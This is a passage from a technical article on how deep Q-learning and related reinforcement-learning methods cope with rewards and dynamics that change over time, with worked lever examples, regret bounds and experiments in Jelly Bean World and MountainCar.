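which stays positive until k reaches 500,000. Up to that point the program prefers a lever that costs it 1 every time, and it loses half a million in reward. At Atari speed this would take about nine hours of play.

The calculation assumes that the buffer is full when the reward flips, that it discards the oldest transition first, that the program samples from it uniformly, and that the Q-value always matches the buffer's average. It also assumes that the program pulls the left lever nearly all the time. A real network needs time to catch up with the average, so it would switch even later. A program that sampled recent transitions more often would switch earlier.

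A bigger loss would normally turn the average negative sooner. If the left lever began to pay −9, this would take only 100,000 pulls. But DQN clips rewards, so it would again take 500,000.

Slow drift can also cause large errors in a buffer of a million transitions. An average over the last n rewards lags a steadily falling payoff by v(n − 1)/2, as the plain average does, but here n stays fixed. If the payoff falls by one millionth per step, the lag is 0.5. A buffer of 10,000 would cut the lag to 0.005, and after the flip from +1 to −1 the program would switch after 5,000 pulls. For the falling lever with v = 0.001 and σ = 1, a window of about 125 rewards has the same noise as the best constant step size and almost the same lag. That is far too few rewards to train a deep network, which needs a large and varied set of examples, so the buffer size that suits the network can be thousands of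 times larger than the one that suits the drift.

### The neglected lever

So far the program has been pulling the lever whose payoff changed. In this example, the left lever pays a steady 1 and the right lever initially pays 0, both without noise. The program has learned both values correctly and prefers the left lever. Then the right lever's payoff jumps to 2.

With α = 0.01, each pull of the right lever removes 1 percent of the error in its Q-value. After n pulls, the Q-value is

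2 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

and it passes 1 when 0.99ⁿ falls below one half, which takes 69 pulls. Under epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.01, the program acts at random once in a hundred steps and picks the right lever in half of those cases. It therefore pulls the right lever once in 200 steps, and 69 pulls take about 13,800 steps on average. With ε = 0 it never finds out.

If the *left* lever's payoff had fallen from 1 to −1 while the right lever's stayed at 0, the program would also have needed 69 pulls to switch levers. But it pulls the left lever at almost every step, so it would have switched after about 70 steps. A program with epsilon-greedy exploration quickly detects that its usual action has become worse, but in this example it takes about 200 times longer to detect that a rarely chosen one has become better. Its rewards don't reveal the missed opportunity, because they still match its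 estimates exactly.

A replay buffer lengthens the delay. If the buffer contains a million transitions, about 5,000 of them record pulls of the right lever, all with a reward of 0. The average reward of these transitions passes 1 only when more than half of them record the new reward, which takes another 500,000 steps.

A higher epsilon shortens the search but costs more while nothing is changing. In this example, exploration costs about ε/2 per step, since half of the random pulls go to a lever that is worse by 1. Each change costs about 138/ε, because the program needs 69 random pulls and gets ε/2 of them per step. If N such changes happen in T steps, the total loss is roughly

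εT/2 + 138N/ε

which is lowest at ε = √(276N/T). For ten changes in a million steps, the best epsilon is about 0.05 and the loss is about 53,000. Whatever N and T are, the best achievable loss with this kind of exploration grows with √(NT).

Even a much cleverer learner would lose some of this reward. The rewards here have no noise, so a single pull would reveal the new payoff, but the learner would still not know when to make that pull. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, analyses this lost reward separately from the reward lost while averaging out noise, and shows that low-noise rewards reduce the second loss but do not remove the need to monitor actions that may improve while untried.

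### Future values and the target network

Real tasks have a discount factor well above 0, such as the 0.99 used in DQN. With that factor, if the program pulls the left lever for a reward of 1 at every step, the payoff is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the reward then drops to 0 permanently, the payoff also drops to 0.

The training target reflects the missing reward immediately, but it also includes 99 percent of the target network's old estimate. Assume that the buffer holds only new transitions and that the network fits its target perfectly before each refresh. The Q-value then falls to 0 + 0.99 · 100 = 99 in the first round and, after the target network copies this value, to 98.01 in the second. After k refreshes, the Q-value is 100 · 0.99ᵏ, so half of the change has passed through after about 69 refreshes. This is the same number as before because the error again shrinks by 1 percent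 each time. With 10,000 steps between refreshes, half of the change takes about 690,000 steps, and 90 percent takes about 2.3 million.

Without a target network, the table would learn faster. With α = 0.01, each update would remove a fraction α(1 − γ) = 0.0001 of the error, so the table would close half of the gap in about 6,900 steps. The product α(1 − γ) also appears in Khodadadian's bound. A discount factor γ near 1 slows tracking even without a target network, and DQN's refresh interval makes it about a hundred times slower still.

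A wrong Q-value does not always lead to a wrong action. The program chooses by comparing Q-values, so an equal error in all of them does not change its choice. Suppose the left lever's reward falls from 1 to −1 and the right lever pays 0. With fresh data on both levers, the first round of training gives −1 + 99 = 98 for the left and 0 + 99 = 99 for the right. The correct Q-values are now −1 and 0, so both estimates are too high by 99. The program already prefers the correct lever, though, because both pulls lead back to the same state and their Q-values therefore include the same outdated estimate of future reward, 99.

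The errors no longer cancel when the actions lead to different places. Suppose the two levers open doors to different rooms at the start of a very long episode. Every step gives a reward of 1 in the left room and 0.5 in the right room, so the rooms have values of 100 and 50. If the reward in the left room drops to 0, the Q-value for the left door has to fall by half before the program chooses the right door, which takes about 69 refreshes. The van in the first example has the same problem because a toll at the far end of the ring road affects only one route.

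In *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026) study when drift changes the best action, using the *action gap*, the difference in payoff between the best action and the runner-up. While the gap is clearly above zero in every state that matters, the best policy stays the same under small changes and the payoffs move smoothly. Near a tie, a tiny change can make the runner-up the best action. If no payoff moves by more than 0.1, a gap above 0.2 guarantees that the best action stays the best.

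Future rewards make it harder to stay within such a margin. Zhang and colleagues show that a change in rewards can move the payoffs by up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99. *Tracking Drift* (2026) derives the same factor for a form of Q-learning that favours some randomness in its choices, and adds a term for changes in transition probabilities that can be even larger. For example, a lever that gives a reward of 1 per pull forever has a payoff of 100. If each pull starts to carry a 1 percent chance of breaking the lever permanently, the payoff drops to 1/(1 − 0.99 · 0.99), or about 50, although the program would still get 99 ordinary pulls for every breakdown.

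### The least that any learner must lose

Better settings would remove many of these delays. To find out what no settings can remove, theorists use *regret*, the reward a program loses compared with always taking the action that is best at that moment. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how it grows for a bandit with K actions, T steps and rewards between 0 and 1. They limit the drift by a variation budget V, which at each step counts only the action whose average reward changes most. For any V between 1/K and T/K, every learner has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

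(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

With two actions, a variation budget of 4 and T = 1,000,000 steps, the regret bound is 2 · 10,000 = 20,000, up to a constant factor. If the payoffs were fixed, the bound would be of order √T, or about 1,000.

The proof uses a pair of levers that is especially hard to learn. Divide the million steps into 200 periods of 5,000. At the start of each period, a coin toss decides which lever is better. The better lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.52, the other gives 1 with probability 0.50, and otherwise both give nothing. Each swap uses 0.02 of the budget, so 199 swaps fit within 4. A program that divides a whole period equally between the levers would measure a difference of 0.02 on average, with a standard error of about 0.014. It therefore has only weak evidence about which lever is better by the time the period ends, and the next coin toss makes that evidence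 useless. Always choosing the wrong lever would lose 0.02 per step, or 20,000 in all. Choosing at random would lose 10,000, and no learner can do much better.

With a larger difference between the levers' payoffs, each mistake would lose more reward, but the program would detect the difference sooner and the budget would allow fewer swaps. A smaller difference would be harder to detect, but each mistake would lose little. The worst case is an intermediate difference, where balancing these effects gives the same cube root as the falling lever did.

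Besbes and colleagues also give a policy, Rexp3, that achieves this order of regret up to a factor that grows slowly with the number of actions. It chooses actions with probabilities that depend on their past rewards, always explores a little at random, and discards everything it has learned at fixed intervals. For the numbers above, it restarts about every 4,400 steps, and their proof gives a loose upper bound on regret of roughly 82,000. In their simulations with two actions whose payoffs rose and fell in waves under a fixed budget, regret grew approximately as T to the power 0.70, close to the predicted two thirds.

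The budget V is fixed in that experiment, so drift becomes rarer as T grows. If payoffs drift at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret. Ten million steps with a budget of 40 give a regret of the order of 200,000, which is still 0.02 per step, so running the program longer does not reduce its average regret. This is the worst case over all the ways the drift could be distributed, and a particular drift may cause much less regret, for example if one lever stays clearly better throughout. But Rexp3 also needs V in advance to choose its restart interval, and few operators of a real system could supply it.

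### Many states, and the cost of updating them

With more than one state, a change in transition probabilities also counts towards the budget, and the program has to travel to a state before it can learn anything there. *Non-Stationarity in RL*, an online overview, describes an algorithm by Cheung and colleagues that estimates rewards and transitions from a sliding window of recent steps. Its regret grows as T^(3/4). Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, cite a better result, of order

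(SAV)^(1/3) · H · T^(2/3)

for a table with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. With one state and one step per episode, this is the bandit formula again. With a thousand states it is ten times larger.

Papadimitriou and Peng then ask how much *computation* a change requires, apart from the difficulty of collecting data. In their problem, the program is told exactly what has changed and has to keep an approximately correct value for the starting state. Each change is as small as possible, moving some probability from one possible next state to another for one action in one state. They prove that, in the worst case, the average time per change is almost proportional to S · A · H. That is nearly the size of the whole problem, so updating the old solution saves little time over starting again.

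The result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture which implies that certain logical puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying every combination. It also implies that searching two large collections of sets for a pair in which one set lies inside the other is slow. Papadimitriou and Peng build a decision problem around that search. Each choice of route leads to a random member of one set from the first collection, which brings a reward only if it also belongs to the current set from the second. The best value is high exactly when the current set and some set from the first collection form such a pair. Moving on to the next set takes only a few small changes to the problem, so a program that could update its value quickly after each change would complete the whole search faster than the conjecture allows. Even a rough estimate of the value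 would be enough, since the program only has to distinguish a value of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100.

Adding a new action is much easier. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose time per addition depends on the length of an episode and the accuracy required, not on the number of states. A new action can only raise the best achievable values, so the algorithm can ignore small improvements and revise each value a limited number of times. This shortcut doesn't work when payoffs drift, because drift moves values both up and down.

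The theorem concerns the worst case and assumes an exact list of states. Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that something similar holds for function approximation, which includes neural networks, but they leave the question open. Most small changes in practice will be easier to handle than the ones in their proof. They suggest exploring more after a change and restarting from scratch once that stops helping.

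### Detecting a change and starting again

Restarting at the right moment requires change detection, a statistical test that signals when recent data no longer fit the earlier environment. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds such tests to a learning algorithm designed for stationary environments. The algorithm runs normally most of the time, but at regular intervals DARLING inserts a probing episode in which it chooses every action at random. It uses the results of these episodes only to look for changes. For each combination of state, action and position in the episode, it tests whether the average reward or the probability of reaching each next state has shifted. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING erases what the algorithm has learned, clears its own records and begins again.

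The random episodes try the neglected lever, since the learner's own data would rarely show that it had improved. DARLING also doesn't have to know how many changes to expect, so it doesn't need V, as Rexp3 does.

For N abrupt changes over T episodes, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove a regret of order

√(S · A · H³ · N · T)

apart from logarithmic factors, along with a lower bound which shows that no algorithm can achieve a better order. For two levers, one state and one step per episode, the formula becomes √(2NT). Ten changes in a million steps then give about 4,500. This is well below the 20,000 from the variation budget, although ten jumps of 0.4 use the same budget of 4. With 200 changes, the formula gives 20,000 again. Few large changes are cheaper than many small ones, provided that the program can recognise them.

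The upper bound holds only under strong assumptions. Payoffs must stay constant between changes, so the theorem doesn't cover gradual drift. Changes must be far enough apart for the tests to gather sufficient data before and after each one. Random actions must also reach every state, at every step of the episode, with at least some minimum probability. In a corridor where only 20 correct choices in a row lead to the far end, a program choosing randomly between two actions gets there about once in a million episodes, so changes would have to be extremely far apart. The learner inside the wrapper must also have near-optimal regret when nothing changes.

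DARLING did well in experiments even where these assumptions failed. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested it on ten small benchmark problems over 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average, and it collected more reward than every competing method. It also performed well under gradual drift. One competitor was MASTER, previously the leading method that needs no advance knowledge of the drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues report an error in its proof that they could not repair. They also calculate that in their simplest tabular setting, MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could raise an alarm.

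None of the benchmarks used a deep network. DARLING's guarantees cover tabular problems and those whose rewards and transitions are linear in features known beforehand. Even a table with 1,000 states, two actions and ten steps per episode requires 20,000 reward tests and 20 million transition tests. DQN has no regret guarantee for DARLING to build on. A program that takes screen images as input may also never encounter exactly the same state twice, so those tests would have almost no data to compare.

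## A simulated world in which rewards reverse

Neither the lever calculations nor the benchmarks for DARLING used neural networks. In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) ran DQN in a small simulated world whose rewards reverse while the program learns. They also ran PPO in the same world for comparison. DQN failed, so they then altered parts of it to find out why.

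### Jelly Bean World

*Jelly Bean World* (Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell, 2020) describes a simulator built at Carnegie Mellon University to test programs that never stop learning. Its world is an endless grid of squares, some of which hold coloured items. The program controls an agent that has a single life. Nobody resets the world after a mistake, and there is no separate test at the end, so losses during learning count in full. The experimenter can make the rewards depend on time.

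Steinparz and colleagues used green and red items, which appear at random and equally often. The agent sees the 11 by 11 squares around it and collects an item by walking over it. At first, a green item gives a reward of +1 and a red one gives −1. These rewards later swap, then swap back. The agent can't see which rewards currently apply, so it can discover a reversal only by collecting an item.

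The experiment had four versions. The values inverted either abruptly or gradually, with a full inversion every 100,000 steps or every million. Each run lasted two million steps, so the slow abrupt version had one reversal, halfway through, and the fast abrupt version had 19. Steinparz and colleagues ran each version with five random seeds.

Both algorithms used the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, a popular software library. For DQN, this meant a replay buffer of a million transitions and an epsilon that fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 200,000 steps. PPO collected 2,048 steps at a time and trained on each batch ten times.

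### DQN and PPO under reversed rewards

DQN failed in all four versions. PPO did best when the values inverted gradually over a million steps, where its rewards stayed close to the best possible. An abrupt reversal after a million steps set PPO back, though it recovered better than DQN. Abrupt reversals every 100,000 steps were the hardest for PPO, and gradual reversals at the same pace were only slightly easier. Steinparz and colleagues published these results as learning curves without a table of scores, which makes the ranking clear but not the size of the differences.

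DQN fails even under gradual change because its replay buffer retains old rewards. If the rewards change linearly and the agent collects items at an even rate, the true reward for green crosses zero at step 500,000, but the average green reward in the buffer stays positive until step one million. After step 1.5 million, the true reward is positive again while the average is still negative, so the average has the wrong sign for half the run. PPO, by contrast, uses batches of 2,048 steps, over which the reward changes by only 0.004.

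With a reversal every 100,000 steps, DQN's buffer covers ten periods, five under each rule. The average recorded reward is close to zero for both colours, so the buffer gives DQN almost no basis for choosing between them. PPO has fresh data, but it gets only about 49 batches between reversals, and its loss function limits how far each batch can move the policy.

Steinparz and colleagues also gave PPO a recurrent network, but it then learned more slowly. When rewards reversed gradually or frequently, the agent often settled on collecting nothing, which is safe but prevents it from learning what the items are now worth.

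A second test used CartPole, a standard exercise in which the program balances a pole on a moving cart. The reward rule stayed the same, but the dynamics changed as the force of each push fell from 20 to 5 and then rose again. When the force changed gradually, DQN never learned to balance the pole, while PPO learned to do so quite well but became less stable once the force began to rise. When the force changed abruptly, both learned at first, but only PPO adapted well afterwards. PPO therefore also outperformed DQN in a second environment and under a second kind of drift, although CartPole is about as simple as Jelly Bean World.

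### Finding the cause

Steinparz and colleagues mainly suspected the replay buffer and the exploration schedule. To test them, they returned to the version with one abrupt reversal after a million steps. They cut the buffer to 100,000 or 5,000 transitions and tried each size with the default exploration schedule and with one that reset epsilon to 1 exactly when the rewards reversed. DQN recovered when they combined a smaller buffer with restarted exploration.

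Steinparz and colleagues also tried buffers from 1,000 to 100,000 transitions in tests that changed what the agent sees instead of the rewards. A smaller buffer helped DQN recover quickly when they rotated the picture by 90 degrees but helped only slightly when they swapped the colours. DQN performed worse when the buffer was too small, and the best size depended on how often the world changed.

Three other changes to DQN needed no information about the timing:

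- *Prioritized replay* samples a transition more often if DQN's prediction for it was badly wrong. Transitions from after a reversal should have large errors, so they should come up more often. In practice this sometimes helped DQN while the rules stayed put, but DQN rarely recovered after a change.
- *Softmax action choice* replaces epsilon-greedy exploration with probabilities that rise with the Q-values. The Q-values were too close together for this to work. If two actions have Q-values of 10 and 10.1, for example, softmax picks the better one only 52 percent of the time, and the agent acts almost at random.
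- *Soft Q-learning* adds a reward for keeping the choice of actions varied, so exploration never stops. It tended to do better than DQN after changes in what the agent saw, but it fell short of PPO, most clearly when rewards changed gradually or often.

The repair that worked therefore depends on knowing when the rewards will reverse, and roughly how often, to choose the buffer. An operator sometimes knows this. For example, a city announces a toll before it starts, so the owner of a delivery van could restart exploration on the morning it takes effect. But a competitor who cuts prices gives no notice, and a gradual change has no single moment at which to restart.

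Restarting the exploration schedule also makes the agent take many random actions, about 105,000 as epsilon falls from 1 to 0.05 over 200,000 steps. That is tolerable once in two million steps of a game. If rewards reversed every 100,000 steps, the schedule would restart when it was only half finished, and the agent would act at random most of the time.

### The same world with other settings

A later experiment in Jelly Bean World suggests that this failure is due in large part to one library's defaults, not just to deep Q-learning itself. In *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Nishanth Anand and Doina Precup (2023) swapped the rewards for red and blue items between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps, again without giving DQN any signal of the change, but they used quite different settings.

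| Setting | Steinparz and colleagues | Anand and Precup, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | 1,000,000 transitions | 8,000 transitions |
| Random actions | 100%, falling to 5% | 10% throughout |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Target network refresh | Every 10,000 steps | Every 200 steps |
| Training update | Every 4 steps | Every step |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001, the best of four |
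| Random seeds | 5 | 30 |

All the differences except the last two help DQN follow a moving payoff. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, half of a change in future rewards passes through the target network in about seven refreshes, or 1,400 steps, compared with about 690,000 steps under the defaults. The learning rate cannot explain the contrast, because the best of the four values was the library's default.

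With these settings, DQN earned 0.192 per step in the tuning runs. Its best result with a buffer of 250,000 transitions was 0.055. A version that was given the current set of rewards, and had a separate output layer for each set, earned 0.247. An ordinary DQN with a short memory and steady exploration therefore earned about 78% as much as this version, though the tuning runs used only three seeds.

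Anand and Precup's world is easier, however. An item whose reward alternates between −1 and +2 gives +0.5 on average, so an agent that collects red and blue items indiscriminately still gets a positive average reward. In Steinparz and colleagues' version, the average is zero. The low score with the large buffer suggests that indiscriminate collecting was not enough to reach 0.192, but the two experiments still measure slightly different abilities.

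DQN also got worse as the swaps continued. Doubling the size of its network prevented this decline. The larger DQN learned slowly at first, but it kept its performance through six million steps and matched the method that Anand and Precup proposed, which splits each Q-value between a slow network and a fast one. They take this to mean that their method is useful when the network is small for the complexity of its world, which will often be the case in worlds more complex than this grid of coloured squares.

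Good settings are also easier to find in hindsight, but somebody who deploys a learning system can tune it only on the past. Anand and Precup picked learning rates by the reward over 1.5 million steps, which included most of the swaps. *Position: Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests the effect of stopping the tuning earlier. In a similar version of Jelly Bean World, a DQN tuned on the first 20 percent of its lifetime started better than one tuned on the whole of it, but did worse overall.

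More recent work indicates that deep Q-learning can adapt slowly even when it stores no old data. In *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Anand and Precup (2026) tested PQN, a descendant of DQN that works without a replay buffer or a target network. PQN had to pick the rewarded action for photographs from five categories, and the right action changed every 100,000 steps without notice. Across 30 seeds, PQN recovered slowly after each change. Neither protecting the network weights that had mattered for earlier tasks nor refreshing little-used parts of the network sped up recovery. Recovery was much faster when Anand and Precup added a table of quickly adjustable corrections to the network's Q-values. One entry in the table can change without affecting the others, which is difficult in a network because all its estimates share weights.

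### Rewarding the agent for surprises

Restarting exploration by hand requires a known date. Steinparz and colleagues' own proposal, Reactive Exploration, lets prediction errors do the job. Alongside the policy, the program trains one model that predicts the next observation and another that predicts the reward. When the world changes, both start to make errors, and the program adds a bonus for visiting the places where they do. The policy learns from the total

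r_total = α · (observation error) + β · ½(reward error)² + (1 − α − β) · r

where r is the real reward and the weights α and β set the size of the bonuses. (This α is unrelated to the step size in Q-learning.)

If α = 0 and β = 0.5, and the reward model predicts +1 for a green item that now gives −1, the prediction error is 2. The bonus is half the squared error, which is also 2, so the total is 0.5 · 2 − 0.5 · 1 = +0.5. The agent therefore benefits at first from continuing to collect green items, even though their real reward is negative. As the reward model learns the new value, the bonus shrinks to zero and only the loss remains, so the agent stops.

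Bonuses of this kind could lead an agent to watch random events indefinitely, because they never become predictable. The observation model therefore works on a compressed version of the picture. The program trains the compression to keep the information needed to work out which action the agent took between two pictures, and features that vary at random don't help with that.

All the published results for Reactive Exploration combine it with PPO. It improved on plain PPO after abrupt reward reversals, at both intervals. It added little when the reversals were gradual, because plain PPO was already close to the best possible. It made the largest difference when the colours of the items and the background changed every 500,000 steps. Plain PPO could learn either colour scheme separately, but after learning one it failed completely when the colours changed and could not learn the other. It recovered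 at once when the old colours returned, so it had not forgotten its earlier skill. With Reactive Exploration, PPO adapted to the new colours, and in a longer run with a single colour change it eventually returned to its earlier peak.

These colour changes also affect the comparison with DQN, because PPO's advantage came from tests in which the agent already knew how to reach an item and only had to learn which colour to choose. Without that knowledge, plain PPO is not a safe alternative. It also failed in CartPole when pushing left began to move the cart right and the cart and pole themselves changed. Reactive Exploration again restored its performance.

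A small bonus for varied actions was less effective. It helped PPO after the colours changed or the picture rotated, but not after rewards reversed. Steinparz and colleagues explain that an agent that can already collect items gains nothing from moving more randomly, whereas a bonus for unexpected rewards leads it to the items whose value has changed.

The reported p-values for the improvement over plain PPO are below 10⁻⁸ for four of the abrupt changes. These values are too small because the test treated every tenth 1,000-step average after the first change as independent. Averages from the same run are related, since an agent that is doing well at one point will probably be doing well a little later. If the same test had compared one overall score per run, with five runs per method, its p-value could not have been below about 0.008. The gains may well be real, but five runs per method are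 too few to establish them as firmly as the reported p-values suggest.

The weights also have to be tuned for each task. In the colour test, α = 0.5 left the real rewards about 15 times as large as the bonus, and PPO behaved as if there were no bonus. Values from 0.85 to 0.95 worked there, while in CartPole the right α was 0.15. Steinparz and colleagues found suitable values by measuring the errors in trial runs, and an operator would have to do the same before knowing what changes will come.

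In Jelly Bean World, green becomes harmful at the same moment that red becomes valuable, so the agent encounters a surprise on its usual path. The environment also does not test the method's hardest case, in which red improves while green stays the same. The agent would then encounter no surprise until it happened to step on a red item, as with the neglected lever.

### Tying exploration to measured drift

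*Tracking Drift* takes up a different question: how random the whole policy should be while the world is changing. It concerns algorithms that reward *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. A weight λ sets how much entropy counts compared with ordinary reward. If ξ is the distance that the best policy has moved since the last step, the cost of a given λ at that step is bounded by

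C₁ · ξ/λ + C₂ · λ

with C₁ and C₂ constant. The first term is the cost of following the change too slowly, and the second is the cost of needless randomness. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so four times as much drift calls for twice the weight on entropy. The best epsilon for the two levers followed a square root too.

A program cannot observe ξ, so the method, called adaptive entropy scheduling, uses prediction errors instead. It takes the 90th-percentile error from each training batch, smooths it over time, and sets λ in proportion to the square root of the smoothed error's average since training began, within fixed limits. The experiments covered 12 tasks, mostly simulated robots, with five seeds each. The changes in the robot tasks were largely to the physics, such as mass, friction or gravity. The table gives the average time to regain the earlier performance level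 after abrupt changes, as a share of all training steps.

| Algorithm | Standard entropy setting | Entropy tied to drift |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 14.0% | 7.7% |
| PPO | 12.1% | 8.4% |
| Soft Q-learning | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| MEow | 11.6% | 6.4% |

Soft actor-critic (SAC) and MEow, a newer related method, are off-policy like soft Q-learning, and both kept their replay buffers through every change. Faster recovery is therefore possible without emptying the buffer, at least for changes of this size.

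The gains may not come from detecting drift. The rule averages over all of training, so it responds weakly to a late change. If the error signal stays at 0.1 for 900,000 updates and then triples for 10,000, λ rises by about 1 percent. SAC also improved on tasks without drift, by 24 percent on one group of robot tasks. A simpler rule that raised λ in direct proportion to the latest errors scored 0.76 overall, compared with 0.78 for a fixed weight and 0.84 for the square-root rule. Part of the benefit probably comes from a better general level of randomness, which careful tuning of the fixed weight might also have provided.

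The result also does not carry over directly to DQN, which has no entropy weight to adjust. The tested algorithm most similar to DQN is soft Q-learning, which recovered more slowly than the other three, with or without the new rule.

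## A simulated car whose engine weakens

In Jelly Bean World, the agent could always walk up to a green item and find out its current value. Some changes prevent this kind of check. For example, a machine that wears out may no longer reach the situations in which it used to succeed, so it gets no new experience to correct its Q-values for them. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, studied this problem with a simulated car and proposed that a learner should gradually forget the values it has stopped checking.

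### Values near a flag that the car no longer reaches

In MountainCar, a standard exercise, a car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. At each step the program pushes the car left, pushes it right or lets it coast. According to Gymnasium's reference page, *Mountain Car*, the engine changes the car's speed by 0.001 per step and gravity changes it by up to 0.0025, so the car can't drive straight up. It first has to back up the left slope to gather speed. Every step gives a reward of −1, and an attempt ends at the flag or after 200 steps.

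Störck and colleagues reduced the engine's force in tiny steps at random times, down to a minimum of 0.00075. On average, the engine loses a quarter of its force over about 800,000 time steps in a run of a million. A swing that used to be long enough then no longer carries the car to the flag, and the program has to learn a longer one.

DQN greatly overestimated the payoffs of states near the flag. Since every reward is −1 and the discount factor in this test is 0.98, all true payoffs lie between −50 and −1, however weak the engine is. DQN's estimates near the flag rose far above zero, even though its training included weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero.

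A likely reason is that the program ran out of examples of success. Reaching the flag ends the attempt, so the training target for that last step is exactly −1 and includes no estimate of future payoffs. The replay buffer held 10,000 transitions, or 50 full-length attempts, so after 50 failures in a row it contained no such step. Every target then depended on the network's own estimate of the next state's value, and near the flag the network was extrapolating. The short memory that helped DQN in Jelly Bean World was a disadvantage here.

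Errors of this kind can reinforce themselves. Suppose an update raises the Q-value of a visited state by 1 and, because all estimates share weights, also raises the estimate for the next state. If the second increase is more than about 1.02, the target (which includes 0.98 times the next state's value) rises by more than the Q-value does, and both keep growing. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) identifies this feedback as the main cause of runaway Q-values in programs that learn from a fixed data set. It also shows that ordinary and extreme inputs are strongly linked in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Positions near the flag are extreme inputs, because the flag stands close to the right-hand end of the car's range.

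With two levers, the program corrects an overestimate by pulling the overrated lever and receiving the true reward. The car can't reach the flag to test its estimate this way, so the error remains and the program keeps choosing actions based on it.

### Double DQN and bounded activations

DQN also has a milder tendency to overestimate because it takes a maximum over estimated values. Suppose three actions are all worth −20 and the program estimates them at −23, −20 and −17. The errors average zero, but the maximum is −17, which is 3 too high, and bootstrapping carries this error to earlier states. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found substantial overestimates in some Atari games and proposed Double DQN to reduce them. In Double DQN, the current network picks the best next action and the target network estimates its value, so an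 action that only one network overestimates does less harm.

Double DQN lowered the estimates on the weakening car, but they still reached about 6,000. Its target network is a delayed copy of the current one, so any large error appears in both. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trains two sets of Q-values that evaluate each other's choices. This reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and beat it on 47 of 57 Atari games. But the rules of Atari games don't change, and if both sets of Q-values lack recent data near the flag, both could easily be wrong there.

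Störck and colleagues then replaced the ReLU units in Double DQN with tanh, a function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. The Q-values now stayed within the possible range throughout, which suggests that the runaway growth depends on unbounded units. But an estimate within that range can still be out of date. For example, a place 10 steps from the flag has a payoff of about −9. If the weaker car needs 60 steps from there, the payoff drops to about −35, but a tanh network could still estimate −9.

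Q-values can diverge even when payoffs don't drift. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained SAC on simulated robots that did not change over time, using a very large network and four updates per step. On a walking robot, 17 of 32 runs diverged so badly within 80,000 steps that an automatic guard stopped them. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations inside the network, prevented this in all 32 matching runs, but those runs had a lower median return.

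In the same experiments, the growth rate of the Q-values' average size by step 15,000 helped predict which runs would fail sooner. It correctly ordered 78 percent of comparable pairs of runs on the walking robot and 98 percent on a four-legged one. At that step, the values were typically still less than a hundredth of the level that triggered the guard. However, the average covers only states in the training batches, so it could miss an error confined to states that a worn machine no longer visits.

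### Space-sampled Value Decay

Störck and colleagues' method, Space-sampled Value Decay (SsVD), borrows from models of how rodents choose between options. In those models, the animal updates its value estimate for the option it chose, and its estimates for the others decay towards a baseline. SsVD extends this decay from unchosen actions to whole states.

With a look-up table, each step has two parts. The program first makes the ordinary Q-learning update for the state it has just visited. It then picks a state s at random from all possible states and moves the Q-values of every action there towards a baseline b:

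Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · b

The forgetting rate η is between 0 and 1. Ordinary updates soon undo the forgetting in states that the program visits often, but in a state it never visits, the Q-value ends up at b.

A neural network has no separate entries to adjust, so SsVD adds a second term to the loss. For each training batch, the program samples p states ŝ and computes

L_F = (1/p) · Σ ‖ Q(ŝ, ·) − (1 − η) · Q⁻(ŝ, ·) − η · b ‖²

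Here Q⁻ is the target network and the dot stands for all actions at once. Training minimises the sum of this term and DQN's usual loss. The added term needs no rewards, so the program can calculate it for states it has never visited.

For MountainCar, Störck and colleagues added 7 sampled states to each batch of 128 transitions and set η to 0.0015 and b to 0. If the target network gives an action −40, the second term pulls the current network towards −39.94. Even with a perfect fit, an unvisited value moves only 0.15 percent of the way to zero at each refresh of the target network, so at 600 steps per refresh it takes about 277,000 steps to halve. The term may help more by holding the network close to its own recent copy at random states, so that an update in the valley can't raise the values near the flag. With SsVD the values stayed at a few tens, and the car reached the flag in nearly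 all the plotted trials.

### When forgetting helps

Consider a state and action that the program last updated τ steps ago, when its estimate had an error of ε. Since then the payoff has moved by at most Δ per step, and the forgetting update has run at every step. Störck and colleagues prove that the current error is at most

(1 − w) · D + w · S, where w = (1 − η)^τ

The weight w is the share of the old estimate that remains. D is the distance between the baseline and the true payoff today, and S = |ε| + Δτ is the largest error the old estimate can now have. The bound is a weighted average of D and S, so forgetting everything at once minimizes it if S is larger than D, and forgetting nothing minimizes it if S is smaller. A program can seldom determine which is larger, so an intermediate rate of forgetting guards against choosing the wrong extreme.

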